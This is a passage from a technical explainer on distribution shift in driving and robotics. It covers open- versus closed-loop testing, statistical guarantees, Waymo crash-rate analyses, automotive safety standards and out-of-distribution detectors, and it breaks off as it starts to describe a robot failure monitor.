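Driving and robot control need a different sort of test. An open-loop test gives the system recorded observations and measures how closely its output matches the expert's actions. It is cheap, safe and easy to repeat. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it observes next, in simulation or in the real world.

An open-loop test can't detect compounding errors, because after every mistake the system starts again from the expert's recorded position. In Waymo's ChauffeurNet experiment, the purely imitative network had a better open-loop score than the final version but drove much worse in closed-loop simulation.

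Open-loop scores can also favour a bad action when there are several good ones. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half of the recorded drivers pass two metres to its left and half two metres to its right. A policy that always passes two metres to the left is off by zero or four metres, so its average error is 2 and its average squared error is 8. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle is always off by two metres, so its average error is also 2, but its average squared error is only 4. This may partly explain how Wayformer could have the smallest distance errors without a good collision rate.

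Closed-loop tests have problems too. A simulator may get other drivers' reactions wrong, which introduces another distribution shift. *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) adds that a system that starts in an unfamiliar position may soon reach a familiar one and succeed from memory. It also objects to reporting only average performance and proposes a generalisation boundary, the greatest distance from the training conditions at which the success rate still meets a chosen threshold.

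For example, suppose two robots stack blocks in arrangements that differ from training by zero to four changes.

| Changes from training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Robot B | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

A and B both average 80%. With a 90% threshold, A's boundary is three changes and B's is zero. With a 70% threshold, A's is still three but B's is four. A is the better choice if the arrangements never differ by more than three changes, and B if they might.

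### Robots on seen and unseen tasks

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scored robots on their attempts at tasks instead of comparing their movements with a recording. The robot's software received a video of a person doing a task, or a detailed written description of the video, and then had to do the same task in the robot's own surroundings. Five tasks had been in the training data and five had not. The table shows success rates in simulation for four of the 15 versions tested. In the last column, the software trained only on ten robot demonstrations of each new task.

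| Software | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen tasks, after ten demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT with DINOv2 | 81% | 2% | 76% |
| XSkill | 79% | 10% | 35% |
| π0.5 | 73% | 9% | 80% |
| VQ-BeT with DINOv2 | 52% | 13% | 35% |

ACT was the best on seen tasks and among the worst on unseen ones, where the best result was only 13%. The last column serves the same purpose as the second wheat detector. It shows that ACT and π0.5 could do most of the new tasks after a handful of demonstrations, so the tasks weren't beyond them. Zhou and colleagues chose simpler tasks for the unseen group, which makes the gap more striking.

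The researchers also varied how far the robot's surroundings differed from the video. The objects could be the same and in the same places, the same but rearranged, or different examples of the same kind. At the hardest level, the robot had to achieve the same result with an object that works differently, such as filling a cup from a tap when the person had used a teapot. Real robots trained on ten demonstrations of each task averaged 42%, 42% and 39% success at the first three levels and 29% at the hardest. Between the third level and the hardest, XSkill fell from 56% to 29%, while ACT stayed at 33%. Each single-system figure comes from about 75 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but XSkill's fall is too large to be chance.

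### Tests that flatter the system

Constructed test data can be too easy. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, may not carry over to natural ones, and they cite a method that improved performance on a standard image benchmark but consistently hurt it on satellite images. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that large gaps remain on natural shifts even for methods that excel on synthetic tests. In WildASR, Whisper transcribed a synthetic childlike voice far more accurately than the speech of real children. Constructed tests are still useful for isolating a cause, provided that researchers also collect real examples.

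A stress test becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between models. When Koh and colleagues trained their tumour classifier several times, its accuracy at the new hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. If those scores follow a normal distribution, an engineer who does ten runs and keeps the best can expect to report about 80% without improving the method. The chosen classifier may really be better at that hospital, but there is no reason to expect the same advantage at another. The risk of being misled this way is considerable in WILDS, which has only one test hospital for this task. Koh and colleagues recommend choosing between versions on a separate validation set with its own distribution shift, and using the test set only for the final evaluation.

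*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method for handling shift is incomplete without a rule for choosing between versions of the trained model. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensors, mostly makes this choice using held-out data from the training groups, which may not resemble the test group. It also reports results with an "oracle" rule, which picks the version that does best on the test group and so uses information that nobody would have before deployment. Scores obtained with the oracle rule aren't comparable with scores obtained without it. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* says that when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz standardised such choices for 14 methods, most of the gains reported in earlier papers turned out to come from inconsistent evaluation.

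Information about the test can leak into a network before any tuning starts. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization doesn't cover pretrained weights, the numbers a network has already learned from another dataset. If that dataset contained sketches, a later test on "unseen" sketches would partly measure what the network had already learned about them.

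## What can be guaranteed about failures that have not yet been seen?

A stress test measures performance in the conditions its designers thought to include. Any guarantee about other conditions requires an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones, and the guarantee is usually weak if the method assumes little.

### Correcting for a known change

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector makes errors in 1% of cases by day and 10% at night. Night-time cases make up 2% of the test data, so the test error is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%. In use, 20% of cases are at night, so the expected error is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, more than twice the test error.

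Importance weighting estimates the error in use from errors on a test with a different mix of cases. Engineers can apply the same correction to training data under covariate shift. Each case's weight w is the frequency of its type in use divided by that type's frequency in the test, so night-time cases get 0.20/0.02 = 10 and daytime cases get 0.80/0.98 = 0.816. The weighted average of the test errors is the estimate.

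The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases determine most of the answer. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is to divide the number of cases by the average of w². That average is 0.98 × 0.816² + 0.02 × 10² = 2.65, so the 10,000 test cases are about as informative as 3,770 cases drawn directly from use. Even that figure is too high here, because the errors are concentrated in the 200 night-time cases. The estimate of 2.8% has a standard error of about 0.43 percentage points, which engineers could match with about 1,460 cases drawn directly from use.

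The correction fails if the test data contain no night driving. The night-time error could then be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall error could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%, and a million more daytime cases wouldn't narrow that range. The method can also fail, less obviously, if all the night-time cases came from well-lit city streets and the car then drives on dark country roads, because the weight of 10 multiplies the error rate for lit streets.

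### A bound that needs few labels

Engineers often have plenty of recordings from a new setting but no labels for them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. Let S be the source, where the training data came from, and T the target, where the system will work. For any classifier h that chooses between two answers and belongs to a class H of candidates:

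ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the error on the target, which we want to know, and ε_S(h) is the error on the source, which an ordinary test estimates.
- ½d(S, T) measures how differently the two settings look to the candidates. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on source data and on target data. This term is the largest such difference over all pairs, and measuring disagreement requires no labels.
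- λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single candidate achieves.

The proof is short. Let h* be the candidate with the lowest combined error.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the target at most ½d(S, T) more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time.
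4. Adding these together gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

The earlier example of cows and camels shows how the bound works. Suppose the only candidate rules are "follow the shape" and "follow the background". They disagree on 14% of the training photographs and 50% of the zoo photographs, so ½d(S, T) is 36%. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time in each setting, so λ is 20%.

| Rule | Error in training | Bound on error in zoos | Actual error in zoos |
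|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 5% | 61% | 50% |
| Follow the shape | 10% | 66% | 10% |

Both bounds hold, but the rule with the lower bound is the wrong choice. For large neural networks, the bound is often useless. A very flexible class usually contains two rules that agree on all the source data but disagree on nearly all the target data, which pushes the bound close to or above 100%.

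Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes an error on the target. In the earlier case of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the disagreement term is zero because the photographs haven't changed. But any classifier gets each photograph wrong under either the old labels or the new ones, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and λ is therefore 100%. People usually assume that λ is small, which is reasonable for a change in the weather but riskier for a move to a country with different road signs.

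### Planning for the worst mix

Importance weighting requires the new mix of conditions, which engineers may not know. A distributionally robust bound instead uses a set of possible mixes, called an ambiguity set, and gives the highest expected error for any mix in the set. The simplest set contains every mix in which no situation is more than k times as common as in the test. Since no weight exceeds k, the error in use is at most k times the test error for any mix in this set. For the pedestrian detector, k = 10 gives a limit of 11.8%, well above the true 2.8%, because the set includes a mix in which every case the detector gets wrong is 10 times as common as in the test.

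That set still excludes any situation absent from the test, because ten times zero is zero. A set defined by Wasserstein distance can include some new situations. This distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If changing the situation by one unit never changes the loss by more than L, and the distributions are at most ρ apart, the expected loss rises by at most L × ρ. For example, if moving a car sideways by a metre changes the loss by at most 0.1, and the new positions are on average within 0.3 metres of the old ones, the expected loss rises by at most 0.03.

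Choosing ρ is difficult because we can't tell from old data how far future data will be from them. For some machines, engineers can derive ρ from physics. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines two layers of control for a machine that copies an expert. The upper layer learns the expert's policy with a training method that penalises errors likely to grow. The lower layer corrects for disturbances and for mistakes in the model of the machine. It keeps the distribution of the machine's real states within a known Wasserstein distance of the intended distribution. This guarantee comes from the design rather than from samples.

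This guarantee requires that engineers know part of the machine's dynamics and that the machine start within a known, bounded region. These conditions fit a problem like wind pushing a drone off course well, but they don't fit vision software misreading a stop sign. Gahlawat and colleagues leave camera-based perception to be added later.

### Ranges instead of averages

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance, and engineers have 99 recorded stops that they didn't use in training. To get a 90% range, they can:

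1. Measure the size of the model's error on each of the 99 stops.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1.5 metres.
3. Report each new prediction as plus or minus 1.5 metres.

If the new stop comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The 90% chance holds for any model, though a poor model will have a wide range. It is only an average over all stops. If one stop in nine is on ice, the range could be right 99% of the time on dry roads and 20% on ice.

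Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by giving each recorded error an importance weight. They assume that the change is a covariate shift and that the engineers know the weights. With the weights from the earlier example, if 97 of the 99 stops were by day and two at night, a new night-time stop has 9.2% of the total weight. The method must allow for an unlimited error on that stop, so any range with more than about 91% coverage is infinitely wide, which makes it useless but not misleading.

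*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption about the type of shift. Engineers choose the weights in advance, for instance giving more weight to recent data, and the guaranteed coverage falls depending on how much each old case differs from the new one. This difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are independent and each is within 2% of the new one by this measure, a 90% guarantee falls to 86% at worst. But engineers can't measure that distance for a future case, so they have to assume that conditions change slowly.

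| Method | What engineers have to know or assume | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | How common each condition will be, and that errors within it stay the same | An estimate of average error |
| Ben-David bound | That some candidate does well in both settings | A limit on average error |
| Distributionally robust bound | How far use can differ from the test | A limit on average error |
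| Weighted conformal prediction | The weights, and that P(y\|x) stays the same | Ranges with chosen average coverage |
| Conformal prediction without exchangeability | How different new cases are from old ones | Ranges with reduced coverage |

### How much does a clean record prove?

Some failures are so rare that a test may never include one. Suppose a failure has probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

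The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a record of this length with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths.

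The same rule applies to specific situations. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If there is one violation, they need about 4,740 encounters in total. A car that passes illegally only once in 2,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, still has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a violation. The encounters also have to be independent and typical of real use, so 3,000 approaches to the same parked bus would be much weaker evidence.

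Engineers usually have some evidence of safety before road testing, and it can greatly change the number of test miles they need. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) considered a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Simulations, or checks on a simple backup system that stops the car, might make the company 90% confident that it has met this goal before road testing begins. If there have been no deaths so far, the most cautious assumption consistent with that confidence is that the remaining 10% probability falls on a death rate just above the human one, because that rate takes the most miles to rule out.

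A company that starts with 90% confidence of success has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The odds have to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. A company that starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so they have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The calculation is sound, but the answer depends heavily on a starting judgement that the company itself may supply, and a company that overstates its confidence will stop testing too soon.

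### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, though not their death rate. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

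The company makes the comparison as follows:

1. It counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA in which anybody was hurt, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. It adjusts the human rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

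The last step is importance weighting by location. The correction in the third step matters less than one might expect. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%, and crashes in which an airbag deployed, which are not corrected this way, are also down by 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving driverless or supervised automated cars. Because companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, the researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, in about 50 million miles, a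 rate 68% below that of human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports an 81% reduction for crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

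The Austin result in the last column means very little. Collision Repair Mag notes that it rests on only about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would be expected to have about two reportable crashes. In San Francisco, where the results differ, the two studies counted different kinds of crash over different periods and used different human drivers for comparison. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars operate. More than half of the human crashes in Waymo's calculation come from San Francisco, so the overall result depends a good deal on that choice. Even if the human crash rate Waymo used there were double the true rate, though, the overall reduction would still be about 76%.

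The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-recorded crashes happen. Waymo's analysis excludes them too, so neither study covers the roads where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes. Another criticism is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. This is a good answer because the airbag and injury results are so similar.

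Human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating the human average is a modest standard. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on current road safety, and the average is the right comparison for that. It would also like to compare against unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and it is unclear which way this biases the result.

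Teoh and colleagues also depend on Waymo for mileage data, which no national rule requires companies to report and Waymo publishes voluntarily. They say their method of reading crash reports is unsustainable as fleets grow. Even so, two quite different methods give similar results for injuries, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets. For deaths alone, Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

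### Why a good average isn't enough

A low overall crash rate only weakly limits the rate in any one situation. If a situation makes up a share q of all miles and the overall rate is r, the rate within it can be as high as r/q. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus. An average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would then allow up to 6,700 per million of those miles, or about one every 150 miles. Nobody thinks Waymo's cars crash that often near school buses, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

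The reduction also varies by type of crash, which the average doesn't show. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The IIHS study suggests this is because Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The injury statistics also don't count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

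Testing every situation separately would take a lot of evidence. For 1,000 situations, each with a permitted failure rate of one in 1,000, the rule of three requires 3,000 encounters without a failure in each situation, or three million in total. Even then, if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit in every situation, about 50 situations would pass by luck.

Software updates weaken the evidence further, because the rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues observe that a fatal crash may force a company to redesign its software, which could make the earlier mileage obsolete. Waymo's analysis combines miles from all its software releases. The company argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and by subtraction more than 80% of the miles came in the 18 months after 2024. But that period included the update that caused some cars to pass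 school buses in autumn 2025.

A single release gives much less information. If one stayed in use for six weeks while Waymo's cars drove two million miles a week, as they did that autumn, it would cover 12 million miles and, at the average rate, have about eight injury crashes. With a count of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about half the observed rate to about twice it, so the company could easily miss a release that was 50% more dangerous.

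Old evidence still has some value if the change was small and engineers can show that it left most behaviour alone, for example by replaying old situations in simulation. Engineers must judge how much value it has. Zhao and colleagues tried to model gradual improvement by fitting reliability-growth curves to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver took over. They checked each curve's past forecasts and corrected later ones for the errors they found. The forecasts help with planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating fewer disengagements as proof of safety, because a company can reduce them without making its cars safer.

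### Safety cases and unknown hazards

Road testing alone can't show that a car is safe, so companies also write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The main claim might be that a car poses no unreasonable risk in a given city. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a camera fails, and support each with tests, analysis or design features.

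Waymo says it evaluates every new software release this way before using it, and treats its crash statistics as a later check on the process. Those statistics support the process as a whole but don't validate each claim in it. The process presumably approved the update that made the cars behave worse around school buses.

International standards set targets for some of a system's parts. Lohn matches the levels in ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, to failure rates, though he cautions that this is a simplification. The level for the most critical functions corresponds to about one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. Even to meet a much weaker target of one failure in 1,000 hours, a vision system that processes ten images a second would need to classify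 99.999997% of them correctly.

Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. If one in ten of the camera's misses is also a lidar miss, they will both miss one obstacle in 10,000. Independence is most doubtful in unfamiliar situations, because two networks trained on recordings from the same fleet will lack examples of many of the same situations.

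ISO 26262 has little to offer when nothing has broken and the software simply doesn't recognise what is in front of it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Change the design or restrict where the car can drive, then test | Confirm that the car handles them |
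| Unknown | Search for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | No action needed |

Companies search for unknown hazards by driving in varied places, generating random situations in simulation, and studying near misses. The standard can't reveal the hazards they miss, so they still have to decide when they have searched enough.

An estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing can help with that decision. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 kinds of event have occurred only once, the next unusual event has about a 3% chance of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in the same conditions, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new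 events will be.

Fixing each hazard as it appears may not reduce the risk quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once every ten million miles. The car then meets a hazard of some kind once every 10,000 miles on average, and fixing one kind removes only 0.1% of these encounters.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, deals with this by treating the safety case as possibly wrong. Phil Koopman, the critic of Waymo's school-bus repairs, led the work on its first draft. The standard requires a company to write a safety case, consider long lists of possible hazards and common mistakes, and have independent assessors examine the argument. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles.

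It also requires the company to keep checking the argument after the cars are on the road, using measurements called safety performance indicators. Each one is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, the indicator is the number of violations per encounter. If that rate goes over the limit, the company has to find out which part of its argument was wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

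## Can a system notice that an input is unfamiliar and respond safely?

A safety performance indicator reveals a problem only after it has happened several times. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch it sooner by scoring how unfamiliar each input seems and raising an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The system then needs a safe way to respond.

### Four ways to score an input

Most detectors use a trained classifier. Its last internal layer represents each input as a list of numbers called features. The classifier turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, and then converts the logits L₁ to L_C into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(L_c) / Σ exp(L_j).

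The simplest detector flags an input when the highest of these probabilities is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this works even though the probabilities are misleading by themselves. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so the detector's AUC for telling noise from digits was 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5.

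Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the logits' overall level. An input with logits of 10, 5 and 5 and an input with logits of 6, 1 and 1 both give the first class a probability of 98.7%. The energy score, −log Σ exp(L_c), does depend on the overall level. It is about −10 for the first input and −6 for the second, so the second counts as less familiar.

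A third type of detector measures how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest value, over all classes c, of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c), where φ is the input's features, μ_c is the average features for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within classes. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 from the class average adds 4 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but 400 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Other detectors use the distance to the nearest training examples.

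The fourth score is disagreement among several models. If two models each give "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%, their predictions agree, and both indicate that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, their average is also 50–50, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. To separate the two cases, engineers subtract the average entropy of the models' predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second.

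A detector that flags inputs on which plausible models disagree can get worse with more training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a simple classifier, where adding familiar data narrowed the range of plausible models. With unlimited data, the models would no longer disagree, even about unfamiliar inputs.

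### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

Training a model to estimate the density p(x) of the training images, then flagging any image with a low density, can fail completely to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 pictures and only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher density. With 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of model also assigned higher densities to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10.

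The main reason is that the house-number pictures have a similar average to the training pictures but vary less around it. Suppose a model has correctly learned that each of 3,072 pixel values is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of a picture is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical training picture but about 768 for one whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the second picture's log density is higher by about 1,152. A plain grey picture of all zeros has the highest density of all, yet the training distribution would practically never produce anything close to it, because nearly all the probability lies further out, where there are vastly more possible pictures.

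The best detector ranks inputs by how much more likely they are under the foreign distribution than under the training one, so even a perfect density model of the training data may not be the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar numbers follow a normal distribution around 0 and foreign ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers flags −2 and 2 equally and has an AUC of 0.86. The AUC approaches 0.92 with a badly wrong model centred far to the left, because that model flags only high numbers.

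### Near and far

Detectors are much better at catching unfamiliar inputs that are far from the training data. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested detectors on 11 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The "near" pictures show things that resemble ImageNet's classes, and the "far" pictures include textures and wild species. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar pictures by mistake.

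| Detector | AUC, near | Missed, near | AUC, far | Missed, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.77 | 73% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 73% | 0.79 | 57% |
| Nearest training examples | 0.76 | 77% | 0.90 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 64% | 0.92 | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 60% | 0.94 | 29% |

Mahalanobis++ rescales the features to equal length before measuring distance. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, also accounts for how much the distances to different classes vary. These averages hide large differences between classifiers. The energy score's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, so an engineer who relied on its average could get a detector barely better than guessing. The ranking also varies. On near pictures for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, top probability beat Mahalanobis++.

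Engineers can also fit a detector to examples of unfamiliar pictures, but the reported gains are mostly illusory. A detector that Lee and Kang fitted this way had mostly learned to recognise the particular collection its examples came from. It missed 5% of new pictures from that collection, but 35% when they left the whole collection out of the fitting. On CIFAR-100, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of VarRatio, which used no such examples.

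The hardest current test uses mislabelled pictures from ImageNet itself. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 ImageNet validation pictures that show something outside the dataset's 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors with one strong classifier and reported the best detector for each dataset, which makes the results look better than they would in practice, because nobody could make that choice in advance. When 5% of familiar pictures were wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, the best detector for each set missed 1.2% of pictures in an easy set of plants, 17% in a well-known set closer to ImageNet's classes, and 65% of the mislabelled ImageNet pictures.

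Better features alone may not solve this. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare pictures with written labels. When they gave one of these models the correct names of the foreign objects, it missed only 6% of them. When they gave it a list of plausible names from a language model instead, it missed 51%. The model's features could separate the pictures given the right names, but engineers don't know in advance what unfamiliar objects a system will encounter.

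### Unfamiliar, uncertain or wrong?

Standard detectors use either a distance score, which measures whether an input's features are unusual, or a probability score, which measures whether the classifier is unsure which label fits. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a network does not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs if it only has to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When the researchers showed such a network pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis score, which is a distance score, had an AUC of 0.54.

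Probability scores also flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a classifier reasonably splits its probability among them. The AUC for separating those pictures from pictures of new classes was only about 0.6.

This criticism is right about near inputs, but a score can measure the wrong thing and still be a useful clue, as it was for the plants. For safety, the score should predict errors rather than novelty. A car needs an alarm when it misreads a sign, whether or not the sign is familiar. Low confidence in a crowded picture helps predict such errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested this, and top probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100.

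Studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) found that methods designed to detect novelty are generally not the best at predicting errors. Detectors can also largely miss shifts that reduce a model's performance. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), one type of shift substantially reduced the performance of models that analyse computer code, yet every detector for classification tasks had an AUC below 0.59.

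Trying to improve detection can cause errors. Li and colleagues used outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a set of images from outside its known classes. The classifier got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes, which it should have classified rather than flagged.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are right. The table shows how much lower the false-alarm rate has to be for a larger share of alarms to be right, if the detector still catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

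| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other, and also reported a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are right.

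Engineers could have the system respond only after three alarms in a row. If errors on successive images were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% (0.05³). The detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar situations, and 87% of its alarms would be correct. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two. Sinha and colleagues describe detection that accounts for such correlations as a largely open problem.

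As with the flooded road, a small chance of danger can justify a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. Here, responding is justified only if ignoring a real alarm would do more than about 53 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Slowing down slightly might meet that condition, but an emergency stop probably wouldn't.

### Watching what the robot does

A robot's own behaviour can also show that something is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and colleagues first published in 2024. It checks for failures that appear as erratic movement or lack of progress. Engineers can set it up with only successful runs and a description of the task.

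The part that detects erratic movement, called STAC, works as follows:

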